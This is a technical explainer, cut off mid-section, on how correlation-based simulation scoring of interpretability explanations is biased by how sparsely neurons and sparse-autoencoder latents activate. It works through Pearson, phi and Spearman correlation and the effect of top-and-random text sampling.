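# Bias of correlation-based simulation scores toward sparsely activating units

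## How simulation scoring works and which units are sparse

Simulation scoring grades a short written explanation of when some part of a language model is active. Another language model, the simulator, reads the explanation and predicts that part's activity on each word of sample passages. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activity. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method to grade explanations of single neurons. Researchers now also use it on the hidden units of sparse autoencoders, most of which are active on only a tiny share of text. A score of 0.5 need not mean the same thing for a unit active on half of all words as for one active on one word in ten thousand.

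### Neurons and sparse autoencoders

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a long series of numbers at each one. A neuron multiplies each number from the layer before it by a weight, adds up the results and applies an activation function to the sum. The output is the neuron's activation on that token. Bau Lab's *Neuron Interpretation* gives an example of a layer with three neurons that use the activation function ReLU, which keeps positive sums unchanged and replaces negative sums with zero. The sums are 0.67, 1.57 and about −3.02, so the activations are 0.67, 1.57 and exactly 0. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, these neurons are in the MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers.

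Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated kinds of input. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One proposed cause is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. This only works if few of the concepts are present at any one time, so if superposition is the cause, the underlying concepts should be sparse.

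A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that tries to recover those concepts. It reads a layer's activations $x$, computes a larger set of hidden values, and rebuilds $x$ from them. In the version that Bricken and colleagues trained, hidden value number $i$ is

$$f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(w_i \cdot (x - b_d) + b_i\big),$$

where $w_i$ is a learned direction and $b_d$ and $b_i$ are learned offsets. Training minimises the rebuilding error plus a penalty on the sum of the hidden values, which pushes most of them to zero on any given token. Their model had 512 neurons in its single MLP layer, and the dictionary they studied most closely had 4,096 hidden units. Papers often call these hidden units "features". The term here is SAE latents, and "unit" covers latents, neurons and any other single number computed from a network's activations that someone sets out to explain.

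According to *autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives*, a 2023 post on early SAE experiments, the offset $b_i$ is nearly always negative. A latent therefore stays at exactly zero until the input aligns strongly with its direction, which filters out weak, noisy matches. Ordinary training puts no comparable pressure on a neuron to stay at zero.

### The three-model procedure

Bills and colleagues set out to explain the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, using GPT-4 as both explainer and simulator. They ran GPT-2 XL on 50,000 text excerpts and kept the 20 that activated each neuron most, according to Atkinson and Feucht's *Automated Interpretability* (2024). *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), which reuses the data, reports that each excerpt was 64 tokens long and that the recordings covered every neuron in every layer.

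Next the explainer received five of the top excerpts, with a preprocessed activation beside each token, and wrote a short explanation. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes the preprocessing, in which negative activations are set to zero and positive ones are scaled to a range of 0 to 10 and rounded to roughly the nearest integer. For a neuron active on fewer than 20% of tokens, the prompt lists only the tokens with nonzero activations, so that long runs of zeros do not obscure the pattern. Rarely active units therefore needed special handling from the start, when the method was applied to neurons.

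The simulator then received the explanation and some new text without the real activations. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) reports that this text consisted of five to ten excerpts. The simulator's instructions stated that activations run from 0 to 10 and that most would be 0. For each token, the simulator assigned a probability to every integer on the scale, and the prediction was the average of the integers weighted by those probabilities. An unsure simulator can therefore predict 0.4 where a confident one would predict 0 or 10.

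Finally, the procedure joins the tokens of all the excerpts into one sequence and correlates the predicted activations with the real, unrounded ones. Bills and colleagues reported many of their scores on a mix of top-activating and random excerpts. They used the correlation as a less compute-intensive substitute for replacing the real activations inside the model with the predicted ones.

OpenAI published explanations for all 307,200 neurons of the subject model. A little over 1,000 of the explanations scored 0.8 or more, and the vast majority scored poorly. Later papers still used the method. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) applies it to models that process images as well as text, *NeuronScope* (2026) defines a faithful explanation by the correlation, and *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) applies the method to SAE latents with Google's Gemini Flash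 as the simulator.

The 2023 post on SAE experiments gives the real activations of one latent on a run of prices. GPT-4 explained that latent as "the dollar sign symbol, which represents amounts in financial data". The explanations "currency symbols" and "prices" are invented for comparison. The predicted rows below are also illustrative, and each gives a 10 to every token that its explanation covers and a 0 to every other token.

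| Token | for | just | £ | 5 | . | 99 | € | 6 | . | 99 | \$ | 9 | . | 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted from "dollar sign" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted from "currency symbols" | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
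| Predicted from "prices" | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

### Correlation, recall and precision

The Pearson correlation asks whether two series rise and fall together. For each token, take the distance of the real activation from its own average and the distance of the prediction from its average, and multiply the two. Add up these products over all tokens and divide by a measure of how much each series varies. With $a_t$ for the real activation on token $t$, $s_t$ for the simulated one, and bars for averages,

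$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)(s_t - \bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t - \bar s)^2}}.$$

The correlation $r$ lies between −1 and 1. A value of 1 means that the points fall on a rising straight line, 0 means that there is no linear relation, and −1 means that the points fall on a descending straight line. Multiplying a series by a positive number or adding a constant to it does not change $r$, so a simulator can use a scale of 0 to 10 for a unit whose activations peak at 5.5. The square of $r$ is the share of the variance in the real activations that the predictions account for after the best linear rescaling, so a score of 0.8 corresponds to 64%.

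If the simulator predicts the same value for every token, the correlation is undefined because its denominator is zero. Bricken and colleagues score these cases as zero. Most occur when the simulator predicts 0 for every token.

The other quantities depend only on whether a unit is active, not on how strongly. The firing rate, $p$, is the share of tokens on which the unit is active. In the price example, the latent is active on 3 of 14 tokens, so $p$ is 21% for that snippet. Recall is the share of truly active tokens that the simulator marks as active. Precision is the share of marked tokens that are truly active. The false-positive rate is the share of truly inactive tokens that the simulator marks as active.

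| Explanation | Recall | Precision | False-positive rate | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dollar sign" | 1/3 | 1 | 0 | 0.55 |
| "currency symbols" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.98 |
| "prices" | 1 | 1/4 | 9/11 | 0.21 |

The correlation falls when either recall or precision falls. Bricken and colleagues value it for this and for taking magnitude into account. They compared one latent with a simple automatic test for Arabic script over 40 million tokens and found a correlation of 0.74, even though Arabic makes up only 0.13% of the training tokens. A latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits, reached only 0.38 against its own test. They attribute most of the low score to the test being too broad, since it also flags hexadecimal strings.

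An explanation can be too broad or too narrow. The research group EleutherAI gives the example of a latent that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". An explanation that mentions only the word "stop" has high recall but low precision. One that specifies "stop" after "don't" has high precision but misses "stop" after "won't". In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang and colleagues tested the GPT-2 XL explanations for both kinds of error. Among the top 0.6% of neurons by GPT-4's own scoring, they found a precision of 0.64, so roughly a third of the positive predictions were wrong.

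Precision depends on how rare the unit is, whereas recall and the false-positive rate need not. Writing $R$ for recall and $F$ for the false-positive rate,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{pR}{pR + (1-p)F}.$$

Suppose a simulator marks every active token as active, along with 1% of the inactive ones. For a unit that fires on 20% of tokens, its precision is 96%. For a unit that fires on 0.1% of tokens, the same simulator has a precision of 9%, because there are about ten false alarms for every true activation.

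### How often units are active

Bricken and colleagues report that their latents typically fire on between one token in a thousand and one in a million. Of the 4,096 latents, 168 never fired on 100 million dataset examples, and another 292 fired on fewer than one in a million. The researchers excluded both groups from their analysis.

The public catalogue Neuronpedia lists a firing rate for each latent it displays. The rate is 0.201%, or about one token in 500, for a latent that responds to text about activation functions and pooling, 0.017% for one that responds to the word "normalize", and 0.003% for one that responds to image-preprocessing code. Ten random excerpts of 64 tokens would contain about one active token for the first latent and most likely none for the other two.

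Some latents fire more often than this. The post *how polysemantic can one neuron be* measured firing rates over about 700,000 tokens. Many latents in its SAEs fired about once per thousand tokens or less often, but a few were active on almost every token. In the post's main SAE, about 30 latents were active on an average token.

It is harder to determine how sparse neurons are. The cleanest comparison comes from Bricken and colleagues, whose subject model used ReLU, so its neurons could be exactly zero. On the random examples in their scoring set, neurons were active on an average of 46% of tokens and latents on 12%. The 12% is hard to reconcile with firing rates of one in a thousand or less. A few very active latents could raise the average, but the median latent was also active on about 9% of tokens, so the "random" examples probably contained far more active tokens than ordinary text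 does. The comparison between neurons and latents on the same kind of examples is still informative, but the absolute figures should not be taken as typical firing rates.

Most language models do not use ReLU, so measuring how often their neurons fire requires choosing a threshold for "active". GPT-2 uses GELU, a smooth activation function that multiplies its input by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below that input. Inputs of −3, −1 and 0.1 give outputs of about −0.004, −0.16 and 0.05. The output gets close to zero for strongly negative inputs but almost never equals it, so counting nonzero values would give nearly every GELU neuron a firing rate of 100%. A threshold of zero discards the small negative values but still counts a trivial output like 0.05 as activity. A higher threshold makes any neuron look sparser.

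Implementation details also affect small activation values. According to the notes to OpenAI's released code, as listed by Ecosyste.ms, the team had run the GPT-2 models with an optimised variant of GELU, an error found in August 2023. The recorded activations therefore differ from those of the original function, and firing rates computed from them apply to the variant.

*Do we need sparsity afterall?*, an exploratory post, gives figures for a more recent model, Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. Its MLP neurons were above threshold on 10–25% of tokens, took both positive and negative values, and produced hundreds of thousands of nonzero activations on a single prompt. The post used only a handful of prompts, so the range is a rough indication at best. Atkinson and Feucht report that neurons in GPT-2 XL activated so rarely on random text that a representative sample was hard to get.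 Neurons are therefore "dense" only compared with latents. Still, a unit active on 10% of tokens fires a hundred times as often as one active on 0.1%, and many latents fire far less often than that.

Preprocessing also converts activations to integers, which turns the weakest positive ones into zeros before the explainer sees them, but the correlation uses the unrounded values. A neuron with a lot of weak activity can therefore lose points for variation that its explainer never saw. This affects a latent with few weak activations much less.

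EleutherAI holds that simulation scoring is biased toward recall, which would make it penalize overly broad explanations too little. Bricken and colleagues ran into a different problem when they reweighted their scored tokens to match real frequencies, because nearly all the weight then fell on tokens where the latents were inactive. They warned that a latent could "score well by almost always predicting zero", but also that even a small false-positive rate would sharply lower an explanation's score, so rarity could hurt a unit's score as well as help it. A correlation computed over mostly-zero data may partly measure how rarely a unit fires, and some of the credit given to SAE latents for having a clear meaning may be due to their rarity.

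## What Pearson correlation rewards when a unit is mostly zero

For a unit that is active on one token in a thousand, a simulator that predicts 0 for every token is right 99.9% of the time. If the score were plain accuracy, an explanation with no content would get a near-perfect score for that unit.

Correlation does not have this flaw, because it is undefined for a constant prediction and Bricken and colleagues count such cases as zero, which is also the average score of a simulator that marks tokens at random. The same applies to an explanation that fits every input. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) imagine a neuron that responds to pets, tested on six pictures of animals, three of them pets. The explanation "animal" fits all six, so its recall is 1 and its precision is 0.5, but its correlation is undefined because the prediction is constant.

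Bricken and colleagues, however, warned about predicting zero *almost* always. The score then depends on the few nonzero predictions, which can be very small. If the simulator's probability-weighted average is 0.02 on every active token and 0.01 on every other token, the prediction scores exactly as well as one of 10 and 0, because correlation ignores scale. If both values were rounded to whole numbers, the prediction would be all zeros and would score zero. Bills and colleagues kept the unrounded averages, but Bricken and colleagues had the language model Claude write a prediction beside each token on a scale of 0 to 9, so differences this small would have disappeared.

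### Correct zeros add almost nothing

We can first ignore activation strength and treat both series as binary, with 1 for active and 0 for inactive. The Pearson correlation of two such series is called the phi coefficient ($\varphi$). Machine-learning papers usually call it the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC).

Let $q$ be the share of tokens that the simulator marks as active. With firing rate $p$ and recall $R$, the unit is active and the simulator marks it on a share $pR$ of tokens. The covariance is $pR - pq$, and the two variances are $p(1-p)$ and $q(1-q)$, so

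$$\varphi = \frac{pR - pq}{\sqrt{p(1-p)\,q(1-q)}}.$$

Precision is $pR/q$. Dividing the top and bottom by $\sqrt{pq}$ gives

$$\varphi = \frac{\sqrt{\text{precision}\times R}\;-\;\sqrt{pq}}{\sqrt{(1-p)(1-q)}}.$$

When the unit is rarely active and the simulator rarely marks it as active, $p$ and $q$ are both close to zero. The second term in the numerator nearly vanishes, the denominator is nearly 1, and $\varphi$ is approximately $\sqrt{\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}$. Neither precision nor recall counts the tokens that the simulator correctly leaves at zero.

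Crall (2023), in *The MCC approaches the geometric mean of precision and recall*, proves this limit and checks the proof with the proof assistant Lean. The result predates its use in machine learning, and Crall credits ecologists with noticing it first. Ecologists measure how often two species occur at the same sites, and they have long worried about "double zeros", the sites where neither occurs. For example, adding swamps and cities to a survey should not change a comparison of two meadow flowers.

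When a unit is mostly zero, the zeros contribute little to the covariance. Under a perfect on/off prediction, each active token contributes $(1-p)^2$ and each inactive token contributes $p^2$. Weighted by frequency, the active tokens together contribute $p(1-p)^2$ and the inactive ones $p^2(1-p)$, so the inactive tokens account for a fraction $p$ of the total. For a unit that fires on one token in a thousand, 999 correct zeros contribute 0.1% of the covariance and the single active token contributes the other 99.9%. For a unit that fires half the time, each kind of token contributes half.

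So a simulator cannot collect points by being right about inactive text. It can certainly lose points by being wrong about it. Crall's limit holds the number of false positives fixed while correct zeros pile up. A real simulator makes mistakes at some rate, and more inactive text brings more of them. With $F$ for the false-positive rate, the phi coefficient becomes

$$\varphi = (R-F)\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{q(1-q)}}, \qquad q = pR + (1-p)F.$$

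The table applies this to the earlier example of a simulator that marks every active token and 1% of the inactive ones.

| Firing rate | Precision | Phi coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 20% | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 1% | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 0.1% | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| 0.01% | 0.01 | 0.10 |

The explanation and the simulator are equally good in every row. Once false positives outnumber true positives, the score falls roughly in proportion to the square root of the firing rate. The simulator would reach 0.9 on the unit that fires on 0.1% of tokens only if it made no more than about one false positive in every 4,300 inactive tokens.

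This fits what happened when Bricken and colleagues reweighted their tokens to match real frequencies. Many latents then scored very close to zero, while the neurons' scores changed less. That result matches their warning about false positives much better than their warning about predicting zero.

EleutherAI argues that correlation is biased toward recall, because a simulator for the "stop" latent could mark "stop" in every context and still achieve a high correlation. Suppose the latent fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", and each of these precedes an eighth of all occurrences of "stop". The broad explanation has a recall of 1 and a precision of 1/4, so the formula gives a $\varphi$ of about 0.5. An explanation that mentions only "don't" has a recall of 1/2 and a precision of 1, which gives about 0.71. On ordinary text, the broad explanation therefore scores lower. EleutherAI's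 objection can still hold if the scored text contains few occurrences of "stop" in other contexts, but that would be a problem with the choice of text.

### Where sparse units do gain

Real activations vary in strength as well as being on or off, and rarity starts to raise the score when strength varies. Suppose a simulator predicts exactly when a unit is active but has no information about how strongly. Let the active values have mean $\mu$, standard deviation $\sigma$, and relative spread $c = \sigma/\mu$.

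The variance of the real activations has two parts. The difference between on and off contributes $p(1-p)\mu^2$, and the differences in strength among active tokens contribute $p\sigma^2$. A perfect on/off prediction captures all of the first part and none of the second. Since $r^2$ is the share of variance that the prediction accounts for,

$$r^2 = \frac{p(1-p)\mu^2}{p(1-p)\mu^2 + p\sigma^2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad r = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{1-p+c^2}}.$$

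For the latent in the price example, $c$ is 0.16 and the formula gives 0.98, which matches the score of the "currency symbols" explanation.

The table gives the score of a perfect on/off prediction for other cases. An exponential distribution, with many weak activations and progressively fewer strong ones, has $c = 1$.

| Relative spread $c$ | $p = 0.001$ | $p = 0.1$ | $p = 0.5$ | $p = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
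| 0.25 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.16 |

A dense unit scores lower because it is rarely off. At a firing rate of 0.9, there is little on/off variation to predict, and most of the variance is in activation strength. A sparse unit's activations stand out against a background of zeros, so a simulator gets credit for predicting when the unit fires, even if it can't predict how strongly. Correctly predicted zeros add almost nothing to the score directly, but they keep the average low, so the active tokens are well above it.

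The gain levels off quickly as firing rate falls. With $c = 1$, going from a firing rate of 0.5 to 0.1 raises the score by 0.11, but going from 0.1 to 0.001 adds only 0.02. In *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) measured firing rates in transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but predict a layer's output from its input. Over 10 million tokens, no ordinary latent in the layer they plotted was active on more than 10% of the data. Those latents would all be in the range where firing rate barely affects the score. This advantage can therefore help sparse units outscore dense ones, but it can hardly explain why one latent outscores another.

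The effect of firing rate need not be large, even between latents and neurons. At the firing rates from Bricken and colleagues' random examples, 12% for latents and 46% for neurons, perfect on/off predictions would score 0.68 and 0.59 if $c$ were 1 for both. The difference in firing rate alone would therefore raise the latents' score by 0.09. Halving $c$ to 0.5 at the latents' firing rate would add about twice as much, so the spread of the active values matters more here than how rare they are. If $c$ were zero, firing rate would make no difference, because perfect on/off predictions would score 1 for both.

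There is little direct evidence about $c$ for real latents. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) tests sparse coding methods on artificial data in which the active strengths follow a log-normal distribution with a $c$ of about 0.25, a value chosen for the experiment rather than measured. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes the strengths of an active SAE latent as covering a very wide range, which suggests a larger value. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports anecdotally that the distribution of strengths often has several peaks, especially in early layers. A latent with half its activations at 1 and half at 10 would have a $c$ of 0.82. On this evidence, values near 1 and values well below 1 are both plausible.

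### Does an on/off prediction capture most of the variance?

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, argue that activation strength hardly matters for SAE latents. They reason that because the latents are so sparse, a binary predictor could capture most of the variance by predicting the latent's average nonzero activation wherever it expected the latent to be active, and zero everywhere else. They compare this to statistical models of data with many zeros, which use one component for the zeros and another for the positive values. They conclude that simulation scoring of SAE latents is mostly a matter of finding the nonzero tokens, and that an explanation should work as a classifier of active and inactive text.

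Their predictor is the perfect on/off prediction from the formula above, so it captures a share $(1-p)/(1-p+c^2)$ of the variance. This share exceeds one half only when $c^2$ is less than $1-p$, which for a sparse latent means the standard deviation is smaller than the mean. With $c = 0.5$ the share is about 80%, and the argument is right. With $c = 1$ it is just under 50%, and with $c = 2$ it is 20%.

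Sparsity matters much less than Paulo and colleagues suggest. As $p$ goes to zero, the share approaches $1/(1+c^2)$, which does not depend on the firing rate. At $c = 1$, the share is 47% for a latent that fires on 10% of tokens and 50% for one that fires on 0.1%. The argument depends on active strengths falling in a narrow range, but Paulo and colleagues argue from sparsity instead of measuring that range.

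Strength may also be worth predicting, whatever its share of the variance. According to *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, a full explanation of a latent must show more than that it is active if and only if a concept is present. It must also explain the strength or argue that the strength has no significance. Quirke and colleagues tested something close to the second option by training transcoders whose latents could only be 0 or 1. When these replaced part of a language model, its next-word predictions were worse than with ordinary transcoders, so strength evidently carries information that the model uses. An active-token score, which leaves out the zeros, would test whether an explanation captures any of that information.

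### A few strong activations can carry the score

An on/off prediction that marks exactly when the unit is active has a limited correlation score, and a simulator can often score higher with an on/off prediction that misses some activations.

Consider 1,000 tokens on which a unit is active ten times, once with a value of 10 and nine times with a value of 1. Suppose that the simulator marks only the peak and predicts 0 for the other 999 tokens. The real activations sum to 19, so their average is 0.019, and the average prediction is 0.001 if the simulator writes a 1 at the peak. Then

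$$r = \frac{10 - 1000(0.019)(0.001)}{\sqrt{109 - 1000(0.019)^2}\;\sqrt{1 - 1000(0.001)^2}} = \frac{9.981}{10.418} \approx 0.96.$$

The simulator has missed nine activations out of ten. Here are some alternatives on the same tokens.

| Tokens marked | Recall | Precision | Phi coefficient | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | undefined | undefined | undefined |
| The peak only | 0.1 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.96 |
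| All ten active tokens | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| The nine weak activations only | 0.9 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.28 |
| The peak and one inactive token | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.68 |

Knowing exactly when the unit is active is worth 0.57, and knowing about one activation in ten is worth 0.96. The reason is that both averages are nearly zero for a mostly-zero unit, so the correlation is close to

$$r \approx \frac{\sum_t a_t s_t}{\sqrt{\sum_t a_t^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t s_t^2}}.$$

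The denominator squares each real activation, so the peak contributes 100 of the total 109. Marking the nine weak tokens as strongly as the peak increases the prediction's size much more than its agreement with the unit.

A latent can therefore score well with a simulator that almost always predicts zero. The simulator gets no credit for the zeros, so it has to find the strongest token, and a single false positive lowers the score to 0.68. An explanation that scores well has got something right about the unit, but it may still be badly wrong about when the unit is active.

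The example is extreme, with a $c$ of 1.42, but the effect does not depend on a single outlier. In the next table, active strengths are exponentially distributed and the simulator has no false positives. It marks either every active token, only those above the unit's average active strength (about 37% of active tokens), or only the strongest tenth.

| Tokens marked | $p = 0.001$ | $p = 0.1$ | $p = 0.5$ | $p = 0.9$ |
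|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every active token | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.30 |
| Those above the average active strength | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| The strongest tenth | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.76 |

For the sparsest unit, a simulator with a recall of 0.1 scores slightly higher than one with a recall of 1. Sparse units have a large advantage in the first row of the table, where the simulator marks every trace of activity, a small advantage in the second row, and none in the third. Dense units score lower mainly when the simulator treats weak and strong activations alike. An explanation that directs the simulator to the strong activations removes most of this disadvantage, whether the unit is a neuron or a latent.

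Real latents behave differently at different strengths. Quirke and colleagues describe one in the small language model SmolLM2-135M that seems to respond to Python documentation strings across the top seven tenths of its activation range. Its weakest activations occur in all sorts of text. If its strengths were exponentially distributed and it fired rarely, marking only the top seven tenths of its activations would score 0.80, and marking all of them would score 0.71. An explanation that mentions only the documentation strings would therefore score higher than one that also covers the weakest activations.

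If a few strong tokens determine most of a simulation score, the score should also vary with the tokens sampled, and it does. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* compares simulation scores for the same latents across different random draws of activating examples. It measures agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 if all the variation comes from stable differences between latents and about 0 if none does. Agreement was −0.02 for latents from the language model Pythia-160M and −0.05 for those from Apertus-8B. Rewording the explanations changed the scores little, with agreement of 0.86 and 0.93 respectively. Dependence on a few tokens could explain the instability across draws, but so could other causes. Purity, a score that ranks whole passages and uses no correlation, was just as unstable across draws.

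### Spearman correlation and tied zeros

Some researchers instead use Spearman's rank correlation, which replaces each value with its rank and then computes the Pearson correlation of the ranks. Bricken and colleagues report it as their main score, and Oikarinen and colleagues list it for later work by Templeton and colleagues. Ranks have no extreme values, so a single activation cannot dominate the score. However, for a sparse unit, the strength of an activation then has almost no effect on the score.

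The zeros of a sparse unit are all tied, and the usual estimator of Spearman's rho gives tied values their average rank (Arends, Lyu et al., 2025, *Spearman's rho for zero-inflated count data*). If a unit has firing rate $p$ and ranks are expressed as fractions of the number of tokens, the inactive tokens fill the bottom $1-p$ of the ranking, so each gets the rank $(1-p)/2$. If the active values are all different, their ranks spread evenly from $1-p$ to 1, with an average of $1-p/2$. The two averages differ by exactly one half, whatever the firing rate. The active ranks have a standard deviation of only $p/\sqrt{12}$.

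The relative spread is therefore $p/\sqrt{12}$ divided by one half, which is $p/\sqrt{3}$. Putting this in place of $c$ gives the Spearman correlation of a perfect on/off prediction,

$$\rho = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{1-p+p^2/3}}.$$

The Spearman correlation with an on/off prediction does not depend on how widely the unit's activation strengths vary. At a firing rate of 0.1, a prediction that marks exactly the active tokens scores 0.998. A simulator that marks the right tokens but ranks their strengths in exactly the reverse order would still score 0.993. On the 1,000 tokens with one peak, marking all ten active tokens gives a Spearman score of 1.00 and marking only the peak gives 0.32, compared with Pearson scores of 0.57 and 0.96. For rare units, the Spearman correlation with an on/off prediction nearly equals the phi coefficient and is just as sensitive to false positives.

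Spearman correlation also has a weakness that penalizes sparse units. The calculation assumes that the simulator gives every inactive token the same value. If the predictions are unrounded averages, some inactive tokens might get 0.010 and others 0.011. This difference barely affects Pearson correlation, but Spearman correlation gives these tokens different ranks. If the simulator finds every active token and orders their strengths correctly, but its predictions for inactive tokens differ by trivial, random amounts, the Spearman correlation is $\sqrt{1-(1-p)^3}$.

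| Firing rate | On/off prediction, inactive tokens tied | Correct order of strengths, trivial differences among inactive tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| 0.9 | 0.52 | 1.00 |

The second simulator has more information than the first, yet it scores 0.05 on the sparsest unit. Rounding the predictions can therefore change whether Spearman correlation favours sparse or dense units.

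Spearman's correlation also depends on the formula used. *Rank-based concordance for zero-inflated data* (Arends, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) studies a definition that compares pairs of observations and does not rescale the result for ties. Its maximum is $1-z^3$, where $z$ is the larger of the two series' shares of zeros. For a unit that is zero on 99.9% of tokens, a perfect prediction would score 0.003 by this definition and 1 by the average-rank method.

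Bricken and colleagues found that Pearson and Spearman scores had almost identical distributions, and they drew the same conclusions from both. This is consistent with the calculations because they drew half of their examples from across each unit's range of activation, so the text they scored had far more active tokens and far fewer tied zeros than ordinary text.

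## How the choice of scored text changes the score

Scoring an explanation on all of a language model's training text would take far too much computation, so researchers usually compute a simulation score from a few hundred tokens. For a unit that is active on one token in a thousand, the way they choose those tokens determines how often the unit is active in the sample, which heavily affects the correlation.

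### Why researchers add strongly activating text

Ten random fragments of 64 tokens often contain no activations of a sparse unit. If activations occurred independently, the chance of finding none would be 53% at a firing rate of 0.1% and 94% at 0.01%. Empty samples are probably more common than that, because real activations cluster. For example, a latent for Arabic script fires many times in an Arabic passage and hardly ever elsewhere. The real activations in an empty sample do not vary, so the correlation is undefined whatever the simulator predicts.

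Bills and colleagues had trouble finding enough activity in random text when they scored neurons. A second reason for their choice of text, according to Atkinson and Feucht, is that a polysemantic neuron may have no simple explanation that covers everything it does. Bills and colleagues wanted to know how well their method would work if someone solved polysemanticity, so they also reported scores from top-and-random sampling, which mixes a unit's most strongly activating texts with random ones.

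In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) applied this to SAE latents. They took one 64-token fragment from each of the first 50,000 lines of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and had GPT-4 explain each unit in the same way as Bills and colleagues. GPT-3.5 then simulated the unit on five other highly activating fragments and five random ones, and the score was the correlation over all 640 tokens. They consider random fragments preferable if the sample is large enough, but note that a random sample of 640 tokens would probably contain strong activations only for the most common latents.

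### Enrichment hides false positives

Top fragments raise the share of active tokens above its natural level. In a million tokens of ordinary text, a unit with a firing rate of 0.1% is active 1,000 times. A simulator with a recall of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 1% marks 900 of those active tokens, along with 9,990 inactive ones. Its precision is 8%, and its phi coefficient, the correlation for on/off data, is 0.27.

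Now suppose the sample consists of five top fragments, where the unit is active on a fifth of the tokens, and five random fragments, where it is never active. The sample has 64 active tokens out of 640, or 10%. The same simulator, given the same explanation, marks as active about 58 of these and about 6 of the 576 inactive tokens, which gives a precision of 91% and a phi coefficient of 0.89.

The choice of text hardly matters for a unit that fires on 30% of tokens. The same simulator scores 0.91 on ordinary text and 0.89 on a sample in which the unit is active on half the tokens. The table shows the same calculation for a better and a worse simulator, both with a recall of 0.9.

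| False-positive rate | Sparse unit, ordinary text (0.1% active) | Sparse unit, enriched sample (10% active) | Dense unit, ordinary text (30% active) | Dense unit, enriched sample (50% active) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.65 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| 1% | 0.27 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| 5% | 0.12 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

Enrichment removes most of the disadvantage that the sparse unit has on ordinary text. It also makes the score much less sensitive to false positives. A fiftyfold difference in the false-positive rate changes the sparse unit's score by 0.53 on ordinary text but only 0.19 on the enriched sample.

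Enrichment can reverse the order of two explanations. One example is EleutherAI's latent for "stop" after "don't" or "won't". On ordinary text, the broad explanation "stop" scored about 0.5, and the narrow one, which covers only "don't", scored about 0.71. In a top-and-random sample, the top fragments contain "don't stop" and "won't stop", and 320 random tokens are unlikely to contain "stop". The broad explanation then produces almost no false positives and scores close to 1, while the narrow one stays near 0.71. EleutherAI's criticism that simulation scoring is biased toward recall therefore holds for top-and-random sampling.

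*Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models* (2024) describes the same weakness. Top-and-random scoring penalises predictions that are too low more than those that are too high, so it tends to accept overly broad explanations. Oikarinen and colleagues confirm this in their sanity checks, where correlation over all the data detects overly broad explanations but top-and-random correlation does not reliably do so.

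### Random-only scores

Cunningham and colleagues worried that top-and-random sampling might make the task too easy, because activations are usually large in the top fragments and small in the random ones. They therefore rescored their units on random fragments alone. They compared SAE latents, individual coordinates of the model's activations, random directions, and directions found by principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA).

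Random-only scores were much lower than top-and-random scores, as Bills and colleagues had found for neurons. The latents still consistently scored higher than the alternatives, especially in the early layers, so top-and-random sampling alone cannot account for their advantage.

Cunningham and colleagues also argue that random-only scores probably understate how well latents do relative to the alternatives. Latents are sparser, so a given fragment contains less of their activity. Their activations are also heavy-tailed, so a small random sample will usually miss the few values far above the rest. The second point is strong because a few large activations can account for most of a correlation.

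However, their random fragments were not a fair sample of ordinary text, because the protocol accepts a fragment only if the unit's activation varies within it. For a dense unit, practically every fragment qualifies. A latent must be active on at least one of the 64 tokens, so it is active on at least 1.6% of the tokens in its "random" fragments, however rare it is. The next table shows the effect on the simulator with a recall of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 1%, assuming activations occur independently.

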